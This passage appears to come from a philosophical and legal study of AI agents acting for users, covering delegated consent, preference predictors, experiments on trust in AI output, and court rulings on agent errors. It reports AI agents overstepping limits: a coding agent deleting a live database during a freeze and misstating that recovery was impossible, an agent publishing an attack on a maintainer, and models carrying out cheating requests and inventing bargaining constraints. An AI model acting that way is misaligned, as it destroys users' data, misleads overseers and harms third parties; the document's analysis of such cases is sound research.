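If we ask instead whether the *agent* consented validly, capacity is the obvious problem. A language model may explain the form better than the receptionist could, but it has no medical records of its own and nothing to lose by sharing Mira's. Voluntariness is doubtful too. The developer trained the agent to complete bookings, and an agent that has learned to tick any box a booking requires isn't making much of a choice. This problem would be worse if the form came from the developer and asked for Mira's own notes.

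A court might still hold Mira to an agreement her software made, partly to protect people who relied on it. That wouldn't show that she had consented, just as paying for a vase she knocked over in a shop wouldn't show that she had wanted to buy it.

### Advance, delegated and predicted consent

Mira might have told the agent months earlier to share her records with any university study that removes her name. If the clinic's study fits that description, the agent passes on her decision when it ticks the box, much as a nurse might by showing a doctor a form Mira had signed. She would have needed adequate information when she gave the instruction, and she must be able to withdraw it.

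A system can go beyond what its user consented to in advance. Tesink and colleagues suggest that a brain implant that adjusts its own stimulation might infringe its user's mental rights when it intervenes in ways she didn't originally agree to. They think the extent of the threat depends partly on how far the device's agency remains separate from hers. Mira's agent could go beyond her instruction more simply, by deciding that a commercial research company is similar enough to a university.

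She might instead have given someone the authority to decide for her, as people do when they name a relative to make medical decisions if they fall unconscious. The relative has to understand the choice, can argue with the doctors, and has to answer to the family afterwards. An agent may be able to argue with the doctors, but it can't be answerable as a relative is. Some decisions also can't be delegated to anyone. For instance, no one can consent to sex through a representative, however well the representative knows their wishes.

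A third possibility is that the agent predicted what Mira would say. But predicting consent isn't the same as having it. If a neighbour takes Mira's car because he is sure she would have lent it to him, he has taken it without her consent, even if he is right. He could have asked her. His prediction would count for much more if she were unconscious and he took the car to drive her to hospital.

### The patient preference predictor

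Doctors often face that kind of emergency, when an unconscious patient needs treatment and has left no instructions. They usually ask relatives what the patient would have wanted. David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies in 2006 and found that such stand-ins correctly predicted patients' preferences 68 per cent of the time. In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler therefore proposed a patient preference predictor, which would estimate what a patient wants from the preferences of people who resemble her in age, sex and other respects.

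Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version in 2024. They would adapt a language model to one patient, using material such as her emails, social media posts and medical records, to estimate which treatment she would choose. Mira's agent already has two years of such material.

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin had objected to the original proposal, arguing that bare statistics about similar people are the wrong kind of evidence for deciding how to treat an individual. We could know that 80 per cent of women Mira's age would refuse a ventilator and still know little about her own reasons. The personalised version does better because it draws on what she has said and done.

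But much of what she wrote was about something else. Suppose she once wrote to a friend that she would rather die than end up in a care home like her aunt's. She may have meant it, or she may have been feeling low that afternoon. A relative who knows her might be able to tell, but the model has only the message. The prediction is also hard to test when it matters most, because an unconscious patient can't say whether it is right. Researchers can compare the model's answers with those of healthy volunteers, but people often change their minds about treatment once they are ill.

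Jakob Mainz has raised a different objection, that patients may also care how other people reach the decision. Mira might want her sister to decide, even if she knew that a model would be right more often. Relying on a prediction of which treatment she prefers would then go against her wishes, even if the prediction were accurate. A hospital could respect such wishes by asking people beforehand whether they want it to use a predictor. Those who agreed would be giving ordinary advance consent.

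These objections are much less serious if the model only advises Mira's sister. She can disregard a remark about a care home, or notice that the model has picked up something she had forgotten. Neither of them would be giving *Mira's* consent. Mira can't consent, so the best anyone can do for her is try to act as she would have wanted.

### If the agent is part of the person

Consent requires a person to exercise some control over what she is agreeing to, and Mira exercised none when the agent ticked the clinic's box. The agent's "I agree" would therefore not be her consent even if, under the extended mind thesis, it counted as something she said herself. A man who mumbles "yes" in his sleep hasn't consented to anything, although the word came from his own brain.

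The thesis removes one way of defending the agent's answer. Mira could have authorised a separate agent to decide for her, but if the agent is part of her, there is no second party to authorise. The answer then counts only if the agent was passing on a decision she had already made, or if she adopts the answer when she learns of it.

On the extended view, a preference that Mira dictated in her notes and still stands by could remain one of her preferences while she is unconscious. A doctor who read it would be learning what she wants, not just what she once wrote down. On either view, the doctor should give great weight to a clear instruction. But a preference isn't consent, since Mira may want a tooth out without having agreed to let this dentist pull it today.

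The extended view matters more for how we may build a predictor. If Mira's notes are part of her mind, training a model on them means searching her mind, so the hospital would need to get her permission while she can still give it. The hospital can't rely on the model's prediction that she would have said yes, because it would already have used her notes to get that prediction.

The same circular problem arises when a developer offers an update and the agent accepts it on Mira's behalf. If the agent is part of her, the developer needs her consent to change it, but the only consent comes from the agent, which the developer wrote and now wants to change.

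## Experiments on how people treat AI output and assign blame

Mira, who accepts nearly everything her agent tells her, is an invented user. Researchers have tested how real people treat AI output, though fewer studies have tested how observers judge those people. Users often adopt an AI system's answers and ideas, but they keep some distance from what it does for them. Observers sometimes hold users responsible for more than the users admit. The results therefore don't fit a simple picture in which users treat the output as their own while everyone else attributes it to the machine.

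### Do users check the answers?

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. The experiments used reworded puzzles because many people have seen the originals.

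In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could choose whether to use a chatbot shown beside each puzzle. The chatbot had a hidden instruction specifying which answer to give. It gave the right answer on about half of the puzzles, and on the rest it confidently gave the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

People opened the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted its right answers 92.7 per cent of the time and its wrong answers 79.8 per cent of the time. Those working alone solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles, while those with a chatbot solved 71.0 per cent when it had the right answer and 31.5 per cent when it had the wrong one. The figures for those with a chatbot include puzzles on which they never opened it. People with a chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, against 65 for those working alone.

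Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning the adoption of an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. The figure of 79.8 per cent probably overstates it, because some people would have given the same wrong answer by themselves. People who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong were right at most 20.2 per cent of the time. If they would otherwise have done as well as the people working alone, the chatbot led them to replace a right answer with a wrong one on roughly a quarter of these puzzles. On most of the others, they would have made the same mistake without it. The chatbot's true effect may be smaller still, since the people who open a chatbot may be the ones who are stuck.

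The second experiment, with 485 people, gave some of them only 30 seconds per puzzle. They solved fewer puzzles but adopted wrong answers about as often as the others did (72.3 per cent against 74.6). Money and feedback made more difference in the third experiment, with 450 people. Some earned 20 cents and entry to a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned at once whether they were right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the others rejected 20.0 per cent.

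Whether the person or the AI answers first may also matter. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), people judged whether twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI system's judgement. When it disagreed with them, they changed their answer 32.72 per cent of the time. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but someone who has already reached an answer can weigh the machine's answer against it.

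These results suggest that many people meet the condition of automatic endorsement, since they seem to accept answers without scrutiny even from a chatbot they first encountered in a survey. Careful users may not meet it, as described earlier.

Participants' trust in the chatbot was easy to shake, though. Clark thinks Otto's notebook would stop being part of his mind if he grew wary of it. By that standard alone, a chatbot could become part of someone's mind and stop being part of it within one session, which is too quick for something meant to work like memory. The constancy condition rules out such cases because nobody in these experiments had relied on the chatbot for long.

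The puzzles also tested reasoning, whereas Otto's notebook holds records. A person can check a puzzle answer by thinking for another minute, but Mira can't check an account number that way. People may therefore check an agent's stored facts even less than they checked the puzzle answers. However, people were more careful when they had something to lose, and a wrong payment costs much more than 20 cents.

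A survey by Lee and colleagues, which Margondai and colleagues summarise, comes closer to everyday use. It covered 936 real uses of generative AI by 319 knowledge workers. Higher confidence in the AI was associated with less critical thinking, but a survey of this kind can't show that the confidence was the cause.

### Do users remember whose idea it was?

Past endorsement requires that a record be there because the person once accepted it. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that Mira would know which of her agent's notes meet this condition.

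The 184 participants, in the United States and Britain, each worked on eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. For each problem, they came up with five ideas of a few words and then wrote a sentence about each idea. A chatbot helped with half of the ideas and half of the sentences, covering all four combinations of help and no help. About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had produced the idea alone or with AI, and then answered the same question about the sentence. Few had guessed there would be a memory test.

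The table gives the estimated share of correct answers.

| Idea | Sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Alone | With the chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With the chatbot | Alone | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| With the chatbot | With the chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

With two possible answers, a person who guessed would be right about half the time. People who had written a sentence about one of the chatbot's ideas were right about its source 37.7 per cent of the time, so they tended to remember the idea as their own. Their average confidence in these cases was about 80 out of 100, and they were nearly as sure when they were wrong as when they were right.

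Working on an idea seems to make it feel like one's own, but wording is different. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that people credited themselves 57 per cent of the time when they had forgotten where an idea came from, but credited the AI 60 per cent of the time when they had forgotten where a sentence came from.

The ideas people took from the chatbot still arguably meet the condition of past endorsement, because people had read its suggestions, picked some and pasted them in. But the study does weaken a person's own word as evidence. If someone asks Mira whether she dictated an entry or the agent inferred it, she may give a sincere, confident and wrong answer. Her belief that she dictated it wouldn't make the entry meet the condition, which concerns what actually happened.

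Because of this confusion, a person can claim credit for a chatbot's idea without lying, or blame herself for its mistake. Zindulka and colleagues point out that if she blames herself, she may underestimate her own expertise.

A smaller study seems to point the other way. Kosmyna and colleagues (also summarised by Margondai and colleagues) had 54 people write essays with a language model, with a search engine or unaided. The language-model group reported the weakest sense of owning their essays, and in the first session 83 per cent of them couldn't accurately quote from the essay they had just written. Other researchers have since published a comment criticising the study's analysis and reporting. Even if the finding holds up, the two studies may be compatible, because an essay may not feel like one's own just after pasting it together but may feel more so a week later, when the memory of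 pasting has faded.

Zindulka's participants couldn't look up their old chats, whereas Mira could look up hers. The participants also made every final choice themselves. Zindulka and colleagues expect people to remember even less when the AI system makes decisions itself, as Mira's agent does, but they haven't tested this.

### Suggestions that change opinions

Mira sent her agent's draft to the builder because it seemed to match exactly what she meant, but reading it may have changed what she meant. Experiments suggest that writing assistants can have this effect.

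Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant biased for or against social media. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that their paragraphs took the assistant's side twice as often as those of people who wrote without AI. When asked for their own view, they were also significantly more likely to share the assistant's.

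Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues ran two experiments on AI autocomplete with more than 2,500 people, published in Science Advances in March 2026. One reason for the research, Williams-Ceci explains in PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, was that people already encounter such assistants in Gmail, Google Docs and social media. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal, and some had an assistant, biased by the researchers, that offered to complete their sentences. When one participant typed "In my view", it suggested that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment.

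Participants then rated their position from 1 to 5. Those with the biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than those without it. About three quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced. Warning participants that the AI could make mistakes didn't protect them from its influence.

The shift also appeared in people who accepted none of the suggestions. They can't have endorsed the suggestions automatically, so the trust-and-glue conditions don't cover this kind of influence. The resulting opinion belongs to the person on any theory, since she holds it in her own head and would give it if asked. We can describe the assistant as a cause of her opinion without counting it as part of her mind.

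*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) tested people on a simulated medical task in which they classified images with help from a biased AI system. When they later worked without it, they kept making the same kind of error as the system. In Hernández-Orallo and Vold's terms, they had learned from the system and no longer needed it, although what they had learned was wrong.

This result makes it harder to assign responsibility. We normally expect people to answer for their opinions, but these participants mostly didn't notice that anything was influencing theirs. Their situation resembles Carter's acquisition manipulation, although a rating taken soon after writing doesn't show whether they could easily give the opinion up or how long the change lasts. The shift was also modest, and an assistant that researchers have deliberately biased may influence people more than an ordinary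 one.

### Does delegating make people less honest?

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues showed participants ten rolls of a die on a screen. Participants earned as many cents for each roll as the number reported, which gave them a reason to cheat by reporting a six every time. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it, and the researchers varied how people instructed the machine. In the second study, 801 people did the same task, but those offered a machine could choose whether to use it. The two studies had very similar results.

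| Who reported, and on what instructions | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| A machine, following rules | Specified what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine, learning from examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports to train it on | About 50% |
| A machine, pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

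Köbis and colleagues explain the decline by how bad people feel about cheating. Someone who writes a rule to report each roll of one as a six has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can get the machine to misreport rolls without explicitly telling it to.

The lowest figure partly reflects the dial's design. It had seven settings, and only the one at the accurate end counted as honest, so a person who chose at random would have counted as honest about 14 per cent of the time. But Köbis and colleagues also analysed the size of the reported rolls, which doesn't depend on this cut-off, and their main findings held.

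The results are less dramatic when people give instructions in ordinary language, as Mira does with her agent. In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions for a human assistant and for a language model. By their own account, about 25 per cent of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly as many as with explicit rules. There was no evidence that people asked the machine to cheat more than the human. In the fourth study, which imitated a tax return, people asked the machine to cheat slightly more. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and a human to declare 85.0 per cent.

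The assistants themselves differed much more. Human assistants carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the requests for full cheating, although they earned more by obeying, while language models carried out about 60 to 95 per cent. These rates may not hold for current agents, because the four models are now old and a firm prohibition at the end of the user's instructions made them cheat much less.

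These findings are informative about how people see an agent's actions, but much less so about the trust-and-glue conditions. Nearly everyone was honest when reporting the rolls themselves, yet many were willing to have a machine lie for them. This is most likely because the machine's lie felt less like their own. People treated human assistants in much the same way, so they seem to regard an agent's actions as those of an employee.

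A supporter of the extended mind could reply that people also deceive themselves, so they can distance themselves from what part of their own mind is doing. That is possible, but the scruples that kept 95 per cent of people honest did not carry over to the machine's reports, and we would expect them to if those reports were simply the person's own behaviour.

Feeling less responsible doesn't make anyone less responsible. A person who sets the dial to maximum profit can foresee roughly what will happen, so we can trace the lie to her choice. The permission Mira gave her agent to pay ordinary bills was as vague as that setting, but she had no reason to expect a false payment and nothing to gain from one.

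The sums of money in these studies were tiny, and the participants had no previous experience with the machines. In both the third and fourth studies, 74 per cent of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future.

### How observers assign credit and blame

There is less research on observers. The most relevant study is *Credit and Blame for AI-Generated Content* (2024), by Brian Earp, who helped propose the personalised preference predictor, and colleagues. It surveyed about 1,800 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. Participants judged a person who had produced something beneficial or harmful with a standard language model, with a model personalised on that person's own earlier work, or without AI.

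People generally gave the user more credit for a beneficial result when the model was personalised. For harmful results, the type of model made no significant difference to how much they blamed the user, with a partial exception among Chinese participants. British participants blamed people more when they used either kind of model than when they used none.

The extra credit may reflect effort and skill, since the user of a personalised model had written the material it learned from and so had done more of the work. Blame may depend more on whether she should have checked the result, which she should have done with either model. The same explanation fits Anna the architect. It is also simpler than supposing that observers see a personalised model as part of its user. If they did, we would expect them to blame the user more for its harmful output as well, and mostly they didn't.

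The study was also about finished work that somebody had chosen to produce, so it doesn't show how people would judge Mira, whose agent acted while she was doing something else.

Two other studies compare AI with human helpers. *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (Jessica He and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 155 knowledge workers, who gave an AI partner less credit than a human partner for an equivalent contribution. Draxler and colleagues, whom Zindulka and colleagues cite, describe an "AI ghostwriter effect", in which people felt little ownership of text that an AI system had written for them but did not publicly name the AI as the author. So when someone leaves the AI out of the credits, we can't infer that she thinks of the words as hers, because she may simply think that a machine doesn't need to be thanked.

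The delegation experiments contain one direct comparison between users and observers. Independent raters judged that 40 per cent of the instructions people wrote for their assistants asked for some cheating. The writers themselves put the figure at 25 per cent. GPT-4 rated the same instructions and put it at 26 per cent, so we can't assume that the human raters were right. They may have read bad intentions into clumsy wording, but the writers also had a motive to describe themselves favourably.

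Few researchers seem to have surveyed ordinary people on the philosophers' question of whether the contents of a notebook or phone count among its owner's beliefs, and none of these studies did. Clark and Chalmers say how we *ought* to use the word "belief", so a survey couldn't refute them, but it could show how far their proposal departs from ordinary usage. Such a survey would be easy to run. Researchers could tell some participants that Mira dictated the builder's account number and others that the agent inferred it, then ask everyone whether, before the payment, she believed the number was right. They could also ask separately whether she *knew* what was in her notes, since people may answer the two questions differently.

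### Comparing users with observers

Users accept some kinds of AI output more readily than others. They often adopt a chatbot's answers, and after a week they may remember its ideas as their own. Their opinions can also move towards a biased assistant's without them noticing. But they are less inclined to claim its wording as their own, and they seem to feel less responsible for its lies than for their own.

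Observers don't treat the AI as entirely separate from its user either. They give a user more credit when the model has learned from her, but they blame her whether or not it has. The one time users and observers judged the same instructions, the observers saw more dishonesty in them than the users did.

Self-interest could explain part of this pattern, because people like to take credit for good ideas and distance themselves from lies. But it can't explain all of it, because nobody gains much by misremembering the source of an idea in an anonymous survey, and Zindulka's participants received no reward for claiming an idea as their own.

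People's feelings of ownership are a poor guide to what is part of their minds, because those feelings change with the type of output and the time since it appeared. Someone can also feel that an idea she read in a newspaper is her own, and nobody concludes that the newspaper is part of her mind. If these feelings were a good guide, the results would support a version of the extended mind thesis that covers an agent's information but not its actions.

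### What an experiment with real agents would need

Nearly all of this evidence comes from chatbots and simple programs that people used for an hour or two at most, whereas Mira has used her agent for two years. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that trust may grow or shrink as people gain experience with a system, and that a system's memory of its user may also have an effect.

Longer studies measure something else. Margondai and colleagues discuss one on colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues. After hospitals introduced routine AI assistance, experienced doctors found growths called adenomas in 22.4 per cent of the procedures they did *without* AI, down from 28.4 per cent before. The doctors may have come to depend on the system, but the study followed only nineteen of them, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. The doctors also weren't asked whose judgement they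 thought they were using.

A better test of the trust-and-glue conditions would follow several hundred people for perhaps nine months while an agent managed their appointments, contacts and small payments. Each person would dictate some notes and the agent would infer others, and a log would record the source of each note. A comparison group would keep the same kinds of information in an ordinary calendar and address book.

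At the start, participants would agree that the researchers could occasionally alter harmless entries, such as a shop's closing time. In the first, third and ninth months, the researchers would then measure four things:

1. Before the participant looks anything up, what does she say the closing time is?
2. Does she act on the altered entry without checking it?
3. When she sees a mixture of entries, can she tell which ones she dictated?
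4. When the mistake comes to light, does she say that she got it wrong or that the agent did?

Separate observers would read about the same mistake and also answer the last question. Some would read that the agent made the mistake, and others that it came from the participant's own address book or from a human assistant. The researchers could also have the agent make small payments, refunding any that went wrong, to see whether people are less ready to claim an agent's actions as their own than its information.

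If users began to describe the agent's errors the way people describe their own memory slips, while observers kept blaming the agent, that would be good evidence for the contrast that present studies only weakly suggest. If users still said "it got it wrong" after nine months, that would suggest that users see the agent as separate from themselves even when they rely on it closely.

The hardest part would be altering the notes. People who know someone may alter their notes have a reason to check them, which would change the trust the experiment is meant to measure. The researchers would therefore have to alter entries rarely, perhaps two or three times in nine months, and would need a large sample to learn anything from so few mistakes.

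## Reported errors by agents, and how courts and statutes assign them

Agents have already made serious mistakes outside experiments, and the people involved have had to say whose mistakes they were. Courts and legislatures must answer the same question, even if no one knows where a person's mind ends.

### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing a coding agent from Replit. The project was under a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent changes to the live system, and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the live database anyway, with data on more than 1,200 executives.

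When Lemkin questioned it, the agent produced an apology for "a catastrophic failure on my part". It also told him he couldn't restore the data, but he restored it by hand. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted responsibility on the company's behalf. He called the deletion unacceptable and, according to NDTV, promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Replit also began automatically separating development databases from live ones.

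Lemkin doesn't seem to have done anything wrong before the deletion, since he had given the right instruction. He told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's statement about the lost data. That is a reasonable lesson about trusting an agent's account of its own work, but it doesn't make the deletion his fault.

### An attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of Matplotlib, a free programming library for drawing charts, rejected a code change from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a blog post attacking him. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the post, which accused him of "gatekeeping" and of rejecting the code because an AI agent had written it.

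The agent's anonymous operator later came forward, and Shambaugh published their account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on his blog, The Shamblog. The operator had set up an OpenClaw agent on an isolated machine, with its own accounts, to fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. When it told them about a comment, they usually replied "you respond, dont ask me".

The operator denies ordering the attack or reading the post before it went out. When the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator told it to act more professionally, and kept it running for six days after the post appeared. The Decoder reports that the operator apologised to Shambaugh, who found the apology half-hearted.

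Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote the post without anyone's instruction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. His main evidence that the agent acted alone is that, during 59 hours of continuous activity, the research and the long posts appeared too quickly for a person to have written them. But the operator could still have given a short instruction, and nobody can check the operator's denial.

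The agent's personality came from a text file that included the line "Don't stand down" and an invitation for the agent to rewrite the file. The operator doesn't know when that line appeared. If past endorsement matters, we can't say whether the line expressed anything the operator had accepted. But the operator could have read the file at any time, and they chose to let a combative agent publish without review. We can trace the harm to that choice even if Shambaugh's most likely explanation is correct.

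The operator had also kept the agent separate from their own accounts and data, so it is a poor candidate for part of their mind. The separation protected the operator's privacy but did not protect Shambaugh, and it does not excuse the operator.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

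Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this a remarkable submission. He found that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". The airline had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

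The phrase about a separate legal entity is Rivers's summary of what the airline's argument implied, though people often attribute it to the airline. The airline's actual argument was stranger in one respect, because it would also have excused the airline for its human staff's mistakes.

Rivers found that the airline itself had been careless. It owed Moffatt reasonable care but hadn't made sure its chatbot was accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another. In effect, he treated the chatbot as a tool and didn't blame a customer for accepting its answer automatically. The reasoning is hard to fault, though a small-claims tribunal doesn't bind other courts and the airline presented little evidence.

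### Vicarious liability

Under vicarious liability, an employer is usually liable when an employee wrongs someone in the course of the job, even if the employer took every care. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist, the cyclist can sue the driver's company as well as the driver. The company profits from the deliveries, decides how its drivers work, and can usually afford to pay. A court can hold the company liable without deciding whether the company has a mind or whether the driver is part of it.

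This rule fits AI agents imperfectly. Under it, the company answers for a wrong that the driver committed, but an AI agent has no legal duties, so strictly speaking it can't commit a wrong. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, which US courts often consult, avoids this difficulty by treating computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

Gervais and Nay would still apply the law on employees and other human agents to AI agents. They argue that anyone who delegates discretion takes on the risk of how the agent uses it, so a person who gives a broad instruction, such as "negotiate the best available terms", is answerable for more of what the agent does.

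The choice between the two approaches matters when everyone has been careful. If an agent is treated as an instrument, its user normally has to pay for an accident only if she was careless, whereas if it is treated like an employee, she has to pay anyway. The employee rule seems fair for an airline but harsh for someone who uses an agent at home. It also doesn't follow from treating the agent as a separate party, since a householder who hires an independent plumber usually isn't liable for the plumber's carelessness.

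### Intent without a mind

Gervais and Nay think the law can deal with agents that seem to act on purpose because legal intent was never simply a report of what goes on in someone's head. They describe three jobs that it does:

1. In contract law, it determines which exchanges are binding. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man said he had signed the sale of his farm as a joke. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious.
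2. In criminal law, it separates deliberate wrongs from accidents. Courts infer it from what people do, and they attribute it to corporations, which have no minds.
3. In the law of civil wrongs, it marks especially risky conduct. A person can count as intending a harm that she knew was substantially certain, even if she didn't want it.

They then separate three questions: whether an AI system is a legal person with rights and duties (status), whose act the law should treat its conduct as (attribution), and how to govern it through measures such as insurance and regulation (governance). A court can attribute an agent's conduct to a company without making the agent a legal person, just as the law already holds owners liable for what their animals do. Unlike an animal, an agent has a designer whose choices a court can examine.

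Two experiments support their view that agents show the signs from which courts infer purpose. In one, an agent had to build a small server program while software files went missing and settings became corrupted. In 50 trials it sometimes gave up, but it never switched goals. In the other, pairs of agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. They invented budget limits and cost constraints that nobody had given them.

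Fifty trials without a change of goal don't rule out a true rate of up to about 6 per cent, and building a server is a narrow test. The negotiations are more useful for assigning liability, because a company that knows its agent may bluff can't easily claim to be surprised when it does. But neither experiment helps us decide whether the purpose belonged to the agent or to the person who wrote its instructions.

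Gervais and Nay would treat the decision to deploy an agent as the intent that contract law requires. That is convenient for contracts, but deploying an agent would be a poor reason to punish anyone, and they agree that criminal law should focus on people who knowingly take unjustifiable risks.

Gervais and Nay's account resembles the parity principle, since both depend on what a state does, not what it is made of. But Clark and Chalmers ask whether a notebook entry helps to produce and explain a person's behaviour, while Gervais and Nay ask whether treating conduct as intentional serves the purposes of the law. An agent's stored guess could meet the legal test without meeting Clark and Chalmers's.

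### Lawyers and invented citations

Courts most clearly treat language models as tools when lawyers file material that the models made up. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm over a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and got the reply that it was.

In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were false. He said he had written the brief, used ChatGPT to improve it, and filed the result without reading it through.

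A lawyer who signs a brief vouches for its contents, so he can't escape a penalty by showing that a program wrote them. For this purpose, the words are his because he adopted them. The courts are penalising something close to automatic endorsement. As a lawyer comes to rely on ChatGPT the way Otto relies on his notebook, he has a better case for saying that it is part of his mind but a weaker defence against a fine.

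### California's ban on blaming the AI

In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. AB 316 added this rule to the Civil Code as section 1714.46, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. *AB 316* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier draft of the bill, found no defendant who had won with this argument and gave Air Canada as an example of one who had tried.

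Business groups feared that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The final text addresses this concern by preserving other defences, including evidence about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and whether somebody else was at fault, and the person suing still has to prove her case.

The statute therefore treats an AI system as something a defendant made or used, and neither a developer nor a user can raise the agent's independence as a defense in itself. The responsibility gap remains, because if both took reasonable care, both may still win, and the victim then bears the loss.

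### Contracts made by software

American law has recognised contracts made by software for more than 25 years. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted in some form, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that a person uses to act or respond without human review. Two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew about the deal or read its terms. The federal E-SIGN Act adds that a contract isn't invalid merely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

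Despite the name, an electronic agent in these statutes is a tool whose operations can count as its user's acts. The statutes give much less guidance on when they do. Gervais and Nay would ask whether the user authorised the system to make the *type* of deal it made. If Mira let her agent buy building materials, she would probably have to pay for tiles she never chose, but not for a car.

The classification matters under one provision. An individual who makes a mistake while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent may be able to cancel the transaction if the program gave her no chance to correct the mistake. She must also report the mistake promptly and must not have benefited from it. For example, if Mira typed 40 boxes instead of 4 when ordering from a tile shop's program, she might be able to cancel the order.

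If her agent entered the number, the shop could reply that no *individual* had made a mistake. She could answer, on the extended view, that the mistake was hers because the agent is part of her. A court would probably side with the shop, because the statute describes programs and individuals separately. Still, people would rarely gain, as she would here, by claiming an agent's error as their own.

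### Software as a product

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies from 9 December 2026 to products newly placed on the market, and member states have to write it into national law. A person harmed by a defective product doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. A court deciding whether an AI system is defective must consider the system's ability to keep learning after sale. The manufacturer can also be liable for defects caused by later updates under its control.

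The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property. It also covers the loss or corruption of data that people don't use professionally, but not purely financial loss. So even in Europe, it would not have helped Lemkin with his business data or Shambaugh with an attack on his reputation, and it wouldn't give Mira back her 4,000 euros.

It might help if a faulty update destroyed her private notes. But her claim would be for lost data, as with lost photographs, and she might have no claim if she could restore the notes from a backup at no cost. In this respect the law would treat the notes as something she has rather than part of her. The European Commission also proposed, then withdrew, a separate directive on AI liability that would have presumed in some cases that the system had caused the harm.

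US courts traditionally treated software as information or a service, which made strict product liability largely unavailable. Gervais and Nay see this changing. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) concerns a fourteen-year-old boy who died by suicide after becoming deeply attached to a chatbot. A federal court in Florida found the allegations sufficient for the case to proceed, but had not yet tested whether they were true. It focused on the chatbot's design and on whether the company could have foreseen such dependence.

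### Who enters the website?

The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose Assistant can shop for its user. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon complained that the Assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent.

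A browser normally sends each website a line of text describing the browser. According to SCC Online (2026), Amazon wanted Perplexity to identify the Assistant in this line, which would have let Amazon block it.

In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon. She thought Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission, whatever its customers had allowed. She also ordered Perplexity to destroy the data its agents had collected, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). An appeal court suspended her order while it considered the case.

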